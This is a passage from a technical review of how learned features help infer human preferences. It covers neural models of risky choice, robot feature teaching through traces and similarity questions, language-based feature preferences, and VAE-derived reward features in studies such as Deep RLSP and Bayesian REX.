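A designer can also fix the form of the calculation and let a network learn the parts. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, did this with 9,831 problems in the same format. Prospect theory sets the value of a gamble at

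V(A) = π(p₁)u(x₁) + π(p₂)u(x₂) + …

where x₁ is the first payoff, p₁ is its probability, u is how good a payoff feels and π is how likely a probability seems. Earlier researchers had written formulas for both curves by hand. Peterson and colleagues let small networks learn the curves and kept the sum.

With a quarter of the data, a model with a learned utility curve u predicted choices better than every hand-written version of expected utility theory, which uses u but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model that learned both u and a curve for weighting probabilities beat every hand-written version of prospect theory with a fifth of the data, roughly 2,000 problems. Each curve depends on a single number, and the theory of learning rates suggests that functions of one input need far fewer labels than functions of a dozen.

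With enough data, an unconstrained network was still the most accurate, predicting the majority's choice in 84.8% of problems, compared with 82.3% for prospect theory with learned curves and 81.4% for expected utility theory with a learned curve. BEAST was more accurate than all of them when the training set was as small as in earlier experiments. Among the hand-written theories, the modern, cumulative version of prospect theory was more accurate than the original on small samples but less accurate on large ones.

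Peterson and colleagues then looked at where the unconstrained network had its biggest advantage, and built a readable model with the same strengths. The model switches between two versions of u and two of π depending on the pair of gambles. When one gamble is plainly better than the other, it uses neither u nor π and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one. The model predicted the majority's choice in 84.2% of problems and needed fewer training problems than the network to do so. When fine-tuned to individuals' choices, it also had a slightly lower error than prospect theory (0.058 against 0.063).

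### Predicting people in a different experiment

All of these results test a model on new problems from the same experiment. People who use preference inference usually want to predict choices in a new setting, where the large dataset helped less. *Modelling dataset bias* trained models on either the 2015 competition data or choices13k, then tested them on both datasets and on the 2018 problems that had the same format.

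| Model | Trained on | Error × 100, 2015 | Error × 100, 2018 | Error × 100, choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | (original settings) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Random forest, designed features | 2015 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Network with prior | 2015 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Random forest, designed features | choices13k | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Network with prior | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
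| Network without prior | choices13k | 1.94 | 2.38 | 1.30 |

A network trained on more than 10,000 online problems predicted laboratory choices about half as well as BEAST did, and less than a third as well as a pretrained network given 90 laboratory problems. In Bourgin and colleagues' test, the prior barely helped on choices13k itself, but here it cut the error on both competitions by around 30%. Designed features improved the random forest by a similar amount.

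In the other direction, with training on the 2015 competition and testing on choices13k, the random forest with designed features did clearly better than the pretrained network. The features may not explain all of this advantage. A random forest averages many trees, which tends to keep its predictions away from 0% and 100%, and this suits the online data. A support vector machine (another standard algorithm) with the same features had an error of 2.24 on choices13k, better than the pretrained network but much worse than the forest. When models were trained on one laboratory competition and tested on the other, the pretrained network did far better than both the forest and the support vector machine.

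The two groups of participants differed most when one gamble stochastically dominated the other, meaning that, for any amount of money, it gave an equal or better chance of winning at least that much. In 95% of such cases, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the better gamble, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants. Since few people want the worse gamble, the researchers suspected that the online participants were choosing more carelessly.

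They tested this by adding noise to the laboratory network's predictions:

new share = 0.276 × 50% + 0.724 × σ(0.624 × log-odds of old share)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the log-odds of a share s are log(s / (1 − s)). The formula describes a group in which 27.6% of people guess and the rest choose less consistently than people in the laboratory. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% will choose a gamble, the formula lowers this to 76%. Fitting only these two numbers reduced the network's error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, lower than that of any other model trained on the 2015 data.

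If 60% of people choose a gamble, they may be nearly indifferent, or most may have a clear preference while many are guessing. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what people prefer as well as what they will click. A network trained on choices13k learns preferences and guessing mixed together. Peterson and colleagues' readable model has a fixed probability for gambles that are plainly worse, and the laboratory data suggest that this probability reflects the behavior of online participants as much as it reflects how people respond to risk.

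Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, found a similar pattern with another measure, the certain amount of money a person considers as good as a given gamble. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with a random forest and another flexible algorithm. The flexible algorithms predicted better within one group of participants, but the economic models carried over more reliably to other groups.

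### Do designed features still help?

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large comparison, tested BEAST-GB, the combination of BEAST and gradient boosting that won the 2018 competition. On two large datasets, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than networks trained on extensive data and dozens of psychological models. In experimental settings it was not trained on, it also predicted choices better than direct extrapolation from behaviour in other settings. Bourgin, Peterson and Griffiths, who had built the earlier networks, co-wrote the paper.

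On choices13k, the prior stopped mattering once the network had thousands of problems, but BEAST-GB still gained from having the theory as an input. This suggests that enough data doesn't necessarily replace the theory. One possible reason for the difference is that a prior only sets the starting point, so training can gradually erase it, whereas a feature remains available for every prediction.

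Designed features of this kind also keep part of the model interpretable. In 2018, the winner's predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so BEAST's mechanisms explain most of what the combined model predicts. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky rewrote BEAST in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* so that gradient descent can fit its parameters directly. In 2026, *How Many Mechanisms?* still used BEAST as its demanding benchmark for the 2018 data.

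Centaur, a model from 2025, has no designed features for gambles. It is a large language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. It predicted behaviour well in several kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, which smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did not do consistently.

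Critics of Centaur argue that accurate prediction does not make it a theory of how people think. Some also suspect that it relies on patterns in a participant's earlier answers and makes little use of the task description. If so, it could predict someone's next choice without having inferred what she wants, and it might be less accurate if the options changed. Centaur also doesn't show that networks can predict choices well from little data, because its developers used far more human choices than choices13k contains, on top of all the text the language model had already learned from.

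## Can people teach the features directly?

Where no theory like BEAST can supply the features, a robot's user may know which features matter to her. She can teach the robot them first, and a few demonstrations or preference labels may then be enough to fit the weights. In experiments, this worked well when an expert taught the features or when only one feature was missing, but less well when novices taught all of them.

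### Teaching a feature by moving the robot

In their 2022 study of robots that carry a cup near a laptop, Bobu and colleagues introduced feature traces. A feature trace is a recorded movement that starts where a feature is strong and ends where it is weak. To teach the feature "being above the laptop", the person and the learner go through these steps:

1. The person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature has its highest value.
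2. She guides the hand away until she is comfortable with the distance, while the robot records its state at each moment.
3. She repeats this in other directions and from other heights.
4. The learner pairs every state in a trace with every later state in the same trace. The earlier state in each pair should have the higher feature value.
5. The learner fits a network φ to these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, which here gives the probability that one state has a higher feature value than another.
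6. It also pairs the starting states of different traces with one another, and does the same with the final states. For these pairs, it trains the network towards a probability of one half, so that all traces begin at the same high value and end at the same low one.
7. It rescales the finished feature so that its weight can be compared with the weights on other features.

The traces in the experiments had 31 states on average. A trace of that length yields 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 comparisons, so ten traces yield 4,650, plus 90 from their starts and ends. Few people would answer that many comparison questions one at a time.

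The learner gets less information than it would from 465 independent comparisons, because all 465 follow from a single ordering of 31 states. Specifying that ordering takes about 113 bits, and much less of that is useful because neighbouring states are nearly identical. A trace can still convey far more information than a preference label, and all of that information concerns a single feature.

Some features need more than a high-to-low movement. One feature in the study penalised the hand for being above either of two objects and, less strongly, for passing between them. To teach it, the person also had to state the feature's strength, as a percentage, at the start and end of some traces.

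### How much the taught features helped

The researchers first checked whether an expert could teach a real robot arm six features. They compared each learned feature with the formula the expert had in mind, at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table or closeness to the laptop. The feature with two objects needed more, and after ten traces the network had learned only its general shape.

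For most features, the network received the 27 position coordinates of the arm's joints and the nearby objects. Adding the hand's orientation made training surprisingly difficult because of misleading correlations among the inputs. The researchers therefore gave each network either positions or orientations, so they still did a small amount of feature design themselves.

Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, with ten traces per feature. Their features were much closer to the intended ones than an untrained network's, and not significantly worse than the expert's. However, all 12 had a technical background, and the researchers had told them which features to teach.

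The main experiments compared taught features with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In the easier version, the robot already had two features and lacked a third. Teaching the missing feature led to a lower reward error than the deep network at every data size, up to ten traces or demonstrations. The error with the taught feature also fell steadily as the expert added traces, while the deep network's error showed no such trend.

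In the harder version, the expert taught every feature from scratch.

| Features in the true reward | Data for taught features | Data for the deep network | Outcome with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 traces, 1 demonstration | 10 demonstrations | Both learned a good reward |
| 2 | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations | Taught features more accurate |
| 3 | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations | 30 demonstrations | Taught features more accurate |

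The researchers repeated both versions with the novices' features. When a novice had taught only the missing feature, the reward was still more accurate than the deep network's, even though the network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When novices had taught every feature, the reward was no longer reliably more accurate. Bobu and colleagues suspect that the awkward simulator was part of the reason, and expect better results from people who can move a real arm.

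### Whether the comparison was fair

The two methods learn from different kinds of input, so it is hard to give them equal amounts of data. The researchers made sure that the deep network received more recorded states. In the three-feature task, its 30 demonstrations contained about 1,920 states, while the other method's traces and demonstrations contained about 1,120.

But a state in a trace may be more useful than a state in a demonstration. Every laptop trace started above the laptop, while good demonstrations avoid that space, so the deep network's training data included few of the states it should penalise. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot failed partly because its training data lacked examples of undesirable states. A deep network that also learned from bad movements might have done better, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of teaching features one at a time from the benefit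 of showing the robot undesirable states.

The true reward also favoured the taught features, because it was a weighted sum of exactly those features. The model that used them therefore had a complete list of features and the correct linear form, while the deep network had to learn both from demonstrations. A real user might forget a feature, or care about something like comfort that she doesn't know how to demonstrate by moving an arm.

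### Asking which movements are alike

People who can't name or demonstrate a feature may still notice when two movements have something in common. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three trajectories and asked which two were most similar. If the person picks A and B, training moves their feature values closer together and pushes C's away. Write d(A, B) for the squared distance between the feature lists φ(A) and φ(B). The network then minimises

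max[d(A, B) − d(A, C) + m, 0] + max[d(A, B) − d(B, C) + m, 0]

where m is the gap that training aims for. If m is 1, d(A, B) is 2 and d(A, C) is 2.5, the first term is 0.5. It falls to zero once A is at least one unit farther from C than from B.

A person can answer these questions without saying which movement she likes, so people with different tastes can help train the same features. Each person then needs to give preference labels only for her own reward.

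The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm, with each trajectory described by 2,037 numbers (97 at each of 21 moments). The simulated person cared about four features. Features learned from 100 similarity answers were no better than those of a random network or an autoencoder, a network that learns from unlabelled data. Features learned from 1,000 answers led to more accurate rewards than either.

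Training the shared features on preference labels worked less well. Those features were often worse than the random network's, apparently because they captured properties that were merely correlated with what the simulated people wanted. In a simpler grid world, spreading the labels over 50 simulated people gave worse features than spreading them over 10. With 1,000 labels, each of the 50 people had only 20.

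In the user study, ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about robot movements that differed in height above the table and distance from the laptop. They then each answered 100 preference questions about an assigned scenario, such as one where smoke in the kitchen meant that the robot should stay high above the table. The features learned from all ten people's answers were about twice as predictive of the two true features as a random network's. They also predicted preferences better, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

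The researchers also trained the features on nine people's answers and tested them on the tenth person's preferences. Accuracy was almost the same, so a new user might not have to answer any similarity questions. A thousand similarity answers would be a lot to ask of one person, but a manufacturer could collect them once for all its customers.

Some participants struggled to weigh one feature against the other. Suppose A and B pass at the same height but different distances from the laptop, while B and C pass at the same distance but different heights. Which pair a person finds more alike may depend on how much they care about height and distance, so similarity answers may contain some of the personal preference that the method tries to leave out.

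### Learning from what people try out

Answering similarity questions is extra work for someone who wants to set up a robot. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) used choices that people already make while customising a robot. They asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small home robot that helped them find objects. The signals showed, for example, that the robot was searching or had found something.

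Participants could browse up to 100 videos, sounds or head movements at a time and use the robot to try any that looked interesting. On average, each person tried 73 options, at about 9 seconds each. Choosing a favourite from three options, the study's other way of designing a signal, took 27 seconds.

The learner treats the options a person tried from a set as similar to one another, and does the same with the options she ignored. It then trains a network with the same kind of loss used for the similarity questions. If someone tries 10 options out of 100, the learner can form 44,100 groups of three, each with two tried options and one ignored, or two ignored and one tried. These labels are crude because two sounds a person ignored may have nothing in common, and people often tried options just to find out what the robot could do.

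To test the features, the researchers recruited 42 new people. Each person worked with one kind of signal and ranked five options at a time, ten times. A ranking of five options implies ten pairwise comparisons, so each person supplied about 100. The researchers trained a reward network for each person on 70% of that person's data and tested it on the rest. They compared networks that used the ready-made features with networks that learned everything from the person's own rankings.

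| Signal | Accuracy learning from raw inputs | Accuracy with exploratory features |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Sound | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Head movement | 56.9% | 97.1% |

The features in the last column came from a network trained on exploratory choices and as an autoencoder at the same time. For video and sound, they improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points and clearly beat the features of a random, untrained network, so people's choices helped. For head movements, they improved accuracy by 40 points, but random features did about as well, so this is little evidence for the value of exploratory choices. The improvement there evidently came from keeping the features fixed, so that the learner didn't have to fit a whole network to about 70 comparisons.

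The accuracies may be high partly because the fifth and tenth rankings consisted of winners from earlier rankings, so the same options came up more than once. Dennler and colleagues also fitted linear rewards to the features and measured how closely the estimated weights matched a stand-in for the person's true weights over 100 comparisons. Features based on exploratory choices scored highest in 13 of 15 tests, but the best score was 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement throughout.

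### Saying which features mattered

When the features already have names, a person can explain her choice as well as make it. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, studied this with an imaginary mushroom forager. Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. The forager says which of two mushrooms she prefers, compares them on each feature separately, and describes the features that mattered to her choice.

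The learner assumes that any feature she doesn't mention didn't affect that choice. It creates new training pairs by swapping those features between the two mushrooms and keeping her answer the same. If she prefers a light green mushroom to a heavy red one because of its colour, the learner adds a pair in which she prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light red one. If she mentions one feature and the mushrooms differ in all six, the other five can be swapped in 31 ways, so one answer becomes 32 training pairs.

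For a linear reward, the swaps push the weights on the unmentioned features towards zero. A swapped feature favours the chosen mushroom in half of the pairs and the rejected one in the other half, so it cannot help explain the answer. If the forager always mentions only colour, the learner has one weight to fit instead of six. It then needs a sixth as many comparisons for the same accuracy, by the earlier formula for the standard error, 2√(k/n).

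In simulations with error-free answers, the full method needed fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons to learn an accurate reward. Its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. A second test used real people's written descriptions of their preferences between flights, which had eight features such as price and number of stops. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, converted each description into a list of the features that mattered. The method again needed fewer pairs.

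The researchers then recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each type of question, and each person answered 30 questions. The results resembled those from the simulations. However, the researchers counted pairs of mushrooms, and someone who used the full method provided up to seven comparisons and a description for each pair, so the study doesn't show that the method needs fewer answers.

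The findings on effort are also uncertain. People who compared mushrooms feature by feature took longer and found the task harder than those who gave only an overall preference. Those who also wrote descriptions had more to do, but they didn't take longer or find it harder than the overall-preference group. With 12 people in each group, that may be due to chance.

### When an unmentioned feature does matter

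A person may not mention a feature because it mattered less than another, and the swaps can then give the unmentioned feature the wrong weight. Suppose the carsick passenger's car now has features for both speed and hard acceleration, and her true reward is still 1 × speed − 3 × hard acceleration. Car A is one unit faster than car B and accelerates one unit harder. She chooses B and says it is because B accelerates gently.

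| Pair | Speed, A − B | Acceleration, A − B | True reward, A − B | Chance she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real pair | +1 | +1 | −2 | 88% |
| The pair with speeds swapped | −1 | +1 | −4 | 98% |

The invented answer is almost certainly right, since she would be even more likely to choose B if it were also faster. But the learner now has two answers of B, one from a pair in which A was faster and one from a pair in which B was. Changing the sign of the speed weight doesn't affect how well it fits the two answers together, and the best fit is zero, although the true weight is 1. If two cars accelerated equally, the learner would predict that she chooses the faster one half the time, when she would actually choose it 73% of the time. Comparisons in which she did mention speed would raise the weight again.

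People also leave out features that didn't differ between the options. If both cars accelerated equally, the passenger would have no reason to mention acceleration. Peng and colleagues allow for this by assuming only that an unmentioned feature was irrelevant to that choice, given the values it had there. Swapping two equal values changes nothing, so the learner infers nothing about acceleration. If they had assumed that an unmentioned feature never matters, the learner would have generated pairs with every level of acceleration and inferred that the passenger doesn't mind it.

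The user study was not a strong test of the assumption, because the researchers gave participants a reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, rather than asking about their own tastes. When only one feature counted, a careful participant would mention only that one, so the assumption held by design. When all six counted, every omission violated it, and the method's advantage was smaller. Researchers also assigned preferences to the participants who described flights.

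A more cautious learner could ask about the missing feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on earlier work in which a robot uses statistical patterns in a person's teaching to detect which features that teaching has left unclear. The robot then adjusts its beliefs about those features and draws the person's attention to them in later comparisons. It still needs to start from a list of candidate features.

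A feature may also matter in some situations and not others, as when someone worries about a utensil near the stove only while the stove is hot. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), people taught a robot how the importance of two features depended on context. The researchers trained models on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100 of a person's answers for each feature. At 100 answers per feature, teaching how context affects even a short list of features could take hundreds of answers.

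### Letting people name their own features

In the mushroom task, the researchers listed every feature in advance, but in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) let people name their own. An annotator watches two videos of a robot at work, describes how they differ, such as in speed or hygiene, and says which video is better in each respect. A single network, built on a pretrained vision-language model, takes a video and a description and produces a score. Because the network uses the wording of the description, it can treat one annotator's "speed" and another's "fast" as the same feature.

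In a task where a robot moved toast onto a plate, annotators compared 295 pairs of videos and gave 1,477 judgements, about five per pair, using 41 different feature names. The features they named also changed as the robot improved. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator first judged whether it made each fold at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment. A list of features written at the start could easily have left out these later ones.

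On four real tasks, robots trained this way beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Unlike the mushroom study, this one also compared separate judgements with an equal number of overall preferences, in simulation. When a robot had to put two objects into the right containers in the right order, it succeeded 84% of the time with separate judgements and 79% with overall preferences, a gap well within the margin of error.

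The difference was much clearer when a robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The initial demonstrations were fast only for the left-hand peg. Separate judgements of speed and position let the robot combine the two and place nuts about 60% faster than it did with overall preferences.

Separate judgements were also about 50% faster to collect per label, because the annotator watches each pair of videos once and then answers several questions. Five judgements still take longer than one overall preference, and they don't show how much speed the person would give up for better hygiene. Torne and colleagues leave that choice to whoever operates the robot, who sets a target score for each feature. A learner would still need labels comparing whole movements to infer the trade-off from a person's choices.

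## Can deep generative models learn the features without preference labels?

Teaching features to a learner takes time from the same people whose preferences it is meant to infer. A deep generative model, a network trained to produce data like its training data, can instead learn features from unlabelled images or recorded movements. In experiments with video games and simulated robots, a few dozen preference labels, or even a few observations, were then enough to find a useful reward. However, these features can miss small details that people care about, and some of the most successful systems also used preference information while learning the features.

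### How a variational autoencoder turns an image into features

Many of these systems use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. One network, the encoder, turns an option into a list of numbers called the latent code, and a second, the decoder, tries to rebuild the option from that code. *Design and Evaluation of Product Aesthetics* (Burnap, Hauser and Timoshenko, 2019) describes a system for judging car designs whose encoder reduced each colour image of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 512.

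For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. Training minimises

reconstruction error + the sum over code numbers of [½(μ² + σ²) − log σ − ½]

The second part is a penalty for complicated codes. It is zero if μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, but then the code contains no information about the image. A code number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.8 to the penalty, so it is worth using only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than 3.8.

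Burnap and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the encoder could give each training image a separate region of the code and effectively memorise the images. The penalty makes the codes of different images overlap, so the decoder has to produce similar images from neighbouring codes. A gradual change in the code then tends to match a gradual change in the image, such as a lower roof or a longer bonnet, even though nobody specifies what any number in the code should mean.

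### Fitting weights on a frozen code

Once the VAE is trained, the learner can freeze the encoder and use the means as features. It then uses preference labels only to fit the weights of a linear reward. The theory of short lists applies, with the length of the code as the number of features. The simple design described earlier needed 400 comparisons to estimate four weights with a standard error of 0.2. For the same accuracy, a code of 64 numbers would need 6,400 comparisons, and a code of 512 would need 51,200.

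Real systems have worked with far fewer preference labels, because a robot can behave well without an accurate estimate of every weight. But fitting weights to a VAE's learned features still takes more labels than fitting them to four designed features, unless the VAE's code also has only four dimensions.

Most of the data these models need is unlabelled. Burnap and colleagues had 7,000 consumer-rated car images and 180,000 unrated ones. The unrated images could help train the encoder and decoder, which the company could reuse for every later design.

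### Inferring preferences from the state of a room

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, used no preference labels at all. If a robot arrives in a room with an intact vase, it can infer that the owner probably doesn't want the vase broken, because she could have broken it already. Their system, Deep RLSP, estimates a reward from one or a few observed states in this way. It repeats three steps:

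1. It starts at the observed state and simulates backwards in time to find out what the person probably did to reach it. It adds up the feature values along the way.
2. From the point where the backward simulation ends, it simulates forwards, assuming that the person wants whatever the current weights say. It adds up the feature values again.
3. It changes the weights in proportion to the backward total minus the forward total.

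Suppose the current weights imply that the owner wants the vase broken. The vase then breaks in the forward simulations, but the backward simulations start from an intact vase, so the update lowers the reward for broken vases. The weights stop changing when the forward and backward totals match.

Lindner and colleagues considered letting a network learn its own features from the same signal, but expected this to fail because one state contains too little information to identify the right features. The network could assign a reward of 1 to the observed state and 0 to every other. A household robot with that reward would try to keep every object where it first saw it.

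They therefore trained a VAE beforehand on 100 recordings of random movement in each environment and used its 30-number code as the features. This code was longer than the input list of joint positions and velocities, so the VAE did not compress the data. It helped by fixing the features before the system received the state it had to explain.

The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies, using states from an agent trained on the true reward. The table shows the total true reward with ten observed states, averaged over three runs.

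| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Average of the observed codes | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

GAIL is an imitation method that also received the action taken in each state and the state that followed. The method in the fourth column uses the same VAE features but runs no simulations. It rewards states whose codes are similar to the average code of the observed states. It did about as well as Deep RLSP at running forwards and hopping, and much better at running backwards. The observed states included speeds, so you can infer much about the goal from a single snapshot of a running cheetah.

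The simulations mattered more for less obvious skills. From one state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over. The simpler methods using the same features produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP needed 50 states to match the original skill fairly closely. These skills had no known reward, so the researchers judged the results by watching videos.

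The unlabelled data had to show the right kind of behaviour. A pendulum that moves at random falls almost at once, so recordings of random movement rarely show it balanced. The researchers added recordings of an expert that could already balance the pendulum for this task. Such recordings may not exist for a new task.

Lindner and colleagues also tried updating the VAE while the system was learning the reward, but this did not improve performance and sometimes made it much worse. Behaviour also got worse when they trained agents more thoroughly on the rewards learned for jumping and balancing. The balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. Even with frozen features, a thorough search could still find behaviour with a mistakenly high reward.

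### Sixty-six labels for an Atari game

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) combined frozen features with preference labels. Their method, Bayesian REX, learned to play each of five Atari games from 12 recordings of mediocre play. Twelve recordings form 66 pairs, and the researchers labelled each pair by the game score, which they hid from the learner. The labels therefore contained none of the mistakes people would have made.

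A network reduced four consecutive frames of the game to 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues trained it on several tasks at once:

- As in a VAE, it had to provide enough information to rebuild the frames.
- From the codes of two consecutive moments, it had to predict the player's action, which encourages it to represent what the player controls.
- From a code and an action, it had to predict the codes that followed, which requires information about short-term changes in the game.
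- It had to predict how much time separated two moments in the same recording, which encourages it to represent progress.
- It had to predict which of two excerpts came from the better recording.

The first four tasks need no preference labels, but the last uses the ranking of the 12 recordings. Bayesian REX therefore used its preference labels first to help learn the features and then to infer the weights.

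Freezing the features made the second step fast. The total reward of a recording is w·Φ, where w is the list of weights and Φ is the sum of the recording's features over all frames. The computer calculates Φ once for each recording, and can then test a new list of weights with 12 short sums. A laptop produced 100,000 plausible lists of weights in about 5 minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to train an agent to play the game for every candidate reward, which would have taken more than ten hours for a single sample.

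The 66 labels could not determine 64 separate weights. They all follow from one ranking of 12 recordings, which contains at most 29 bits. The 12 lists of feature totals can also differ in at most 11 independent directions. In the other directions, nearly any weights fit the labels equally well, so positive and negative samples largely cancel when the learner averages them. The learned reward can still be good if the 12 recordings differ in the ways that matter for the score.

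The researchers trained agents on the learned rewards and compared three ways of training the features. They used both the average of the sampled rewards and the single most probable reward, and the table shows the higher of the two scores.

| Game | Best recording | Features from the unlabelled tasks | Features from the ranking | Features from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 180 | 4,276 | 5,870 |
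| Breakout | 32 | 367 | 410 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 479 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 683 | 675 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 396 | 1,482 | 1,119 |

With features learned from both the ranking and the unlabelled tasks, the agent beat the best recording in every game. With features from the unlabelled tasks alone, it did so only in Breakout and Seaquest, and it scored zero in Enduro. The ranking evidently mattered more. Adding the unlabelled tasks to it helped in three games and hurt in two, though some of these differences are small. The choice of reward also mattered a great deal in Enduro, where the two versions that used both the ranking and the unlabelled tasks scored 488 and 135.

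Christiano and colleagues' 5,500 labels per game are not directly comparable to the labels in Bayesian REX, because theirs came from people who watched short clips, while Bayesian REX ranked each pair of recordings by their exact scores.

The large number of samples also lets the learner estimate how uncertain its reward is. In Beam Rider, an agent that did nothing survived for nearly 100,000 steps, and its average predicted total reward was higher than that of agents that played properly. But the 5th percentile of its prediction was −1,557, compared with 32 for the best of those agents, which shows that the labels did not really support the high average.

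This check failed in Seaquest because doing nothing looked best even at the 5th percentile. After the researchers added one ranked recording of an idle player, the method correctly rated doing nothing as the worst option. As with the Pong rallies described earlier, a little feedback on the bad behaviour itself was very effective.

### Why reconstruction can lose a decisive detail

The failures with unlabelled tasks alone point to the main objection to these features, which is that a VAE keeps whatever helps it reconstruct its input. A large but unimportant part of an image usually helps more with this than a small part that people care about.

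Suppose the cup-carrying robot's camera takes images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all. Changes in the kitchen lighting brighten or darken all the pixels together, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In 5% of images, the coffee is about to spill, which darkens 10 pixels by 0.8.

| Pattern | Calculation | Variance, summed over pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 7,056 × 0.1² | 70.6 |
| Coffee about to spill | 10 × 0.8² × 0.05 × 0.95 | 0.3 |

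In the simplest VAE, both networks are linear and the reconstruction error is half the squared error in the pixels. Such a VAE uses a code number for a pattern only if the pattern's variance is greater than 1, so it would represent the lighting and ignore the coffee, even though the owner cares only about the coffee. Two images that differed only in the coffee would then have the same features, so the robot could not learn from preference labels to avoid a spill.

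A designer can reduce the penalty on complicated codes. Lindner and colleagues' VAE multiplies it by 0.001, which would lower the threshold in this example from 1 to 0.001. The VAE would then represent the coffee, provided the code had enough numbers. But it would also represent many other minor patterns, such as reflections and the grain of the table. Each of them would need a weight, so a more complete code requires more preference labels.

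The code can also contain a detail in a form that a weighted sum cannot use. Tien and colleagues' feeding robot needed the distance between a spoon and a mouth. A code might contain both positions, but no weighted sum of positions equals a distance. To make useful information easier to extract with a weighted sum, Brown and colleagues limited most of their training tasks to a single layer on top of the code.

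Their visualisations gave mixed evidence about what the features contained. In Enduro, where the player scores by overtaking, some features rose when the player passed other cars and others fell when cars passed the player. In Space Invaders, the decoder reproduced the enemy ships but seemed to leave out the player's own ship. Brown and colleagues think the code probably still contained information about the ship, because the network needed it to predict the player's actions. If so, the prediction task preserved information that reconstruction alone might have lost.

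Lindner and colleagues encountered a clearer limit in a set of simple grid worlds. In one, the agent earned a reward for being at a particular door, a location with nothing to make it stand out. The researchers did not expect a network to discover from unlabelled data that this location mattered, so they kept the designed features. Such a door matters only because of people's preferences, so someone has to provide that information.

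### Car designs and paintings

Product designers have reason to want features from unlabelled images, because consumer ratings are expensive. According to Burnap, Hauser and Timoshenko, a carmaker typically spends between $100,000 and $1 million on a single "theme clinic", where a few hundred consumers rate proposed designs. Their 2019 system predicted the appeal of new designs from images, improving on a baseline by 38% and substantially outperforming networks pretrained on other images.

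This is evidence that a compressed code can preserve what people respond to, even though small details matter in car design. One example is the "Hoffmeister kink", a bend at the lower rear corner of a BMW's side windows. But besides reconstruction, the training objective rewarded the system for predicting the ratings, identifying attributes such as brand and body type, and marking which pixels belonged to the car. That last task directed the code away from the background.

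The researchers also predicted the ratings with a deep network instead of a weighted sum, because people judge a car's appearance as a whole. The system predicts how appealing consumers generally find a design, so the study doesn't show how many ratings it would take to learn one person's taste.

Learned features can help even when they outnumber the original measurements. In *Improving Preference Prediction Accuracy with Feature Learning*, Burnap, Ren and colleagues (2014) studied 6,556 people who had bought one of 212 car models. They described buyers by variables such as age and income, and cars by variables such as price and weight. They learned extra features with two methods that did not use the purchases as labels. One was sparse coding, which describes each buyer or car as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early generative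 model with one layer of features.

| Features | Accuracy in predicting the purchased car |
|---|---|
| Original variables | 71.0% |
| With sparse coding | 76.4% |
| With a restricted Boltzmann machine | 81.4% |

All three versions used the same linear reward. It included the product of every buyer feature with every car feature, so tripling both feature lists gave about nine times as many weights. The method therefore made better use of a large set of purchases, but did not reduce the number of labels needed.

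The test may also exaggerate the improvement. Nobody had recorded which cars the buyers rejected, so the researchers paired each purchased car with four others, chosen according to market share. They trained on three of each buyer's four pairs and tested on the fourth. Because all four pairs included the same purchased car, a model could do well by memorising what each buyer had bought, which is easier with more features. A follow-up by Burnap, Pan and colleagues, *Improving Design Preference Prediction Accuracy using Feature Learning*, again reported better predictions with learned features, this time using over a million purchase records.

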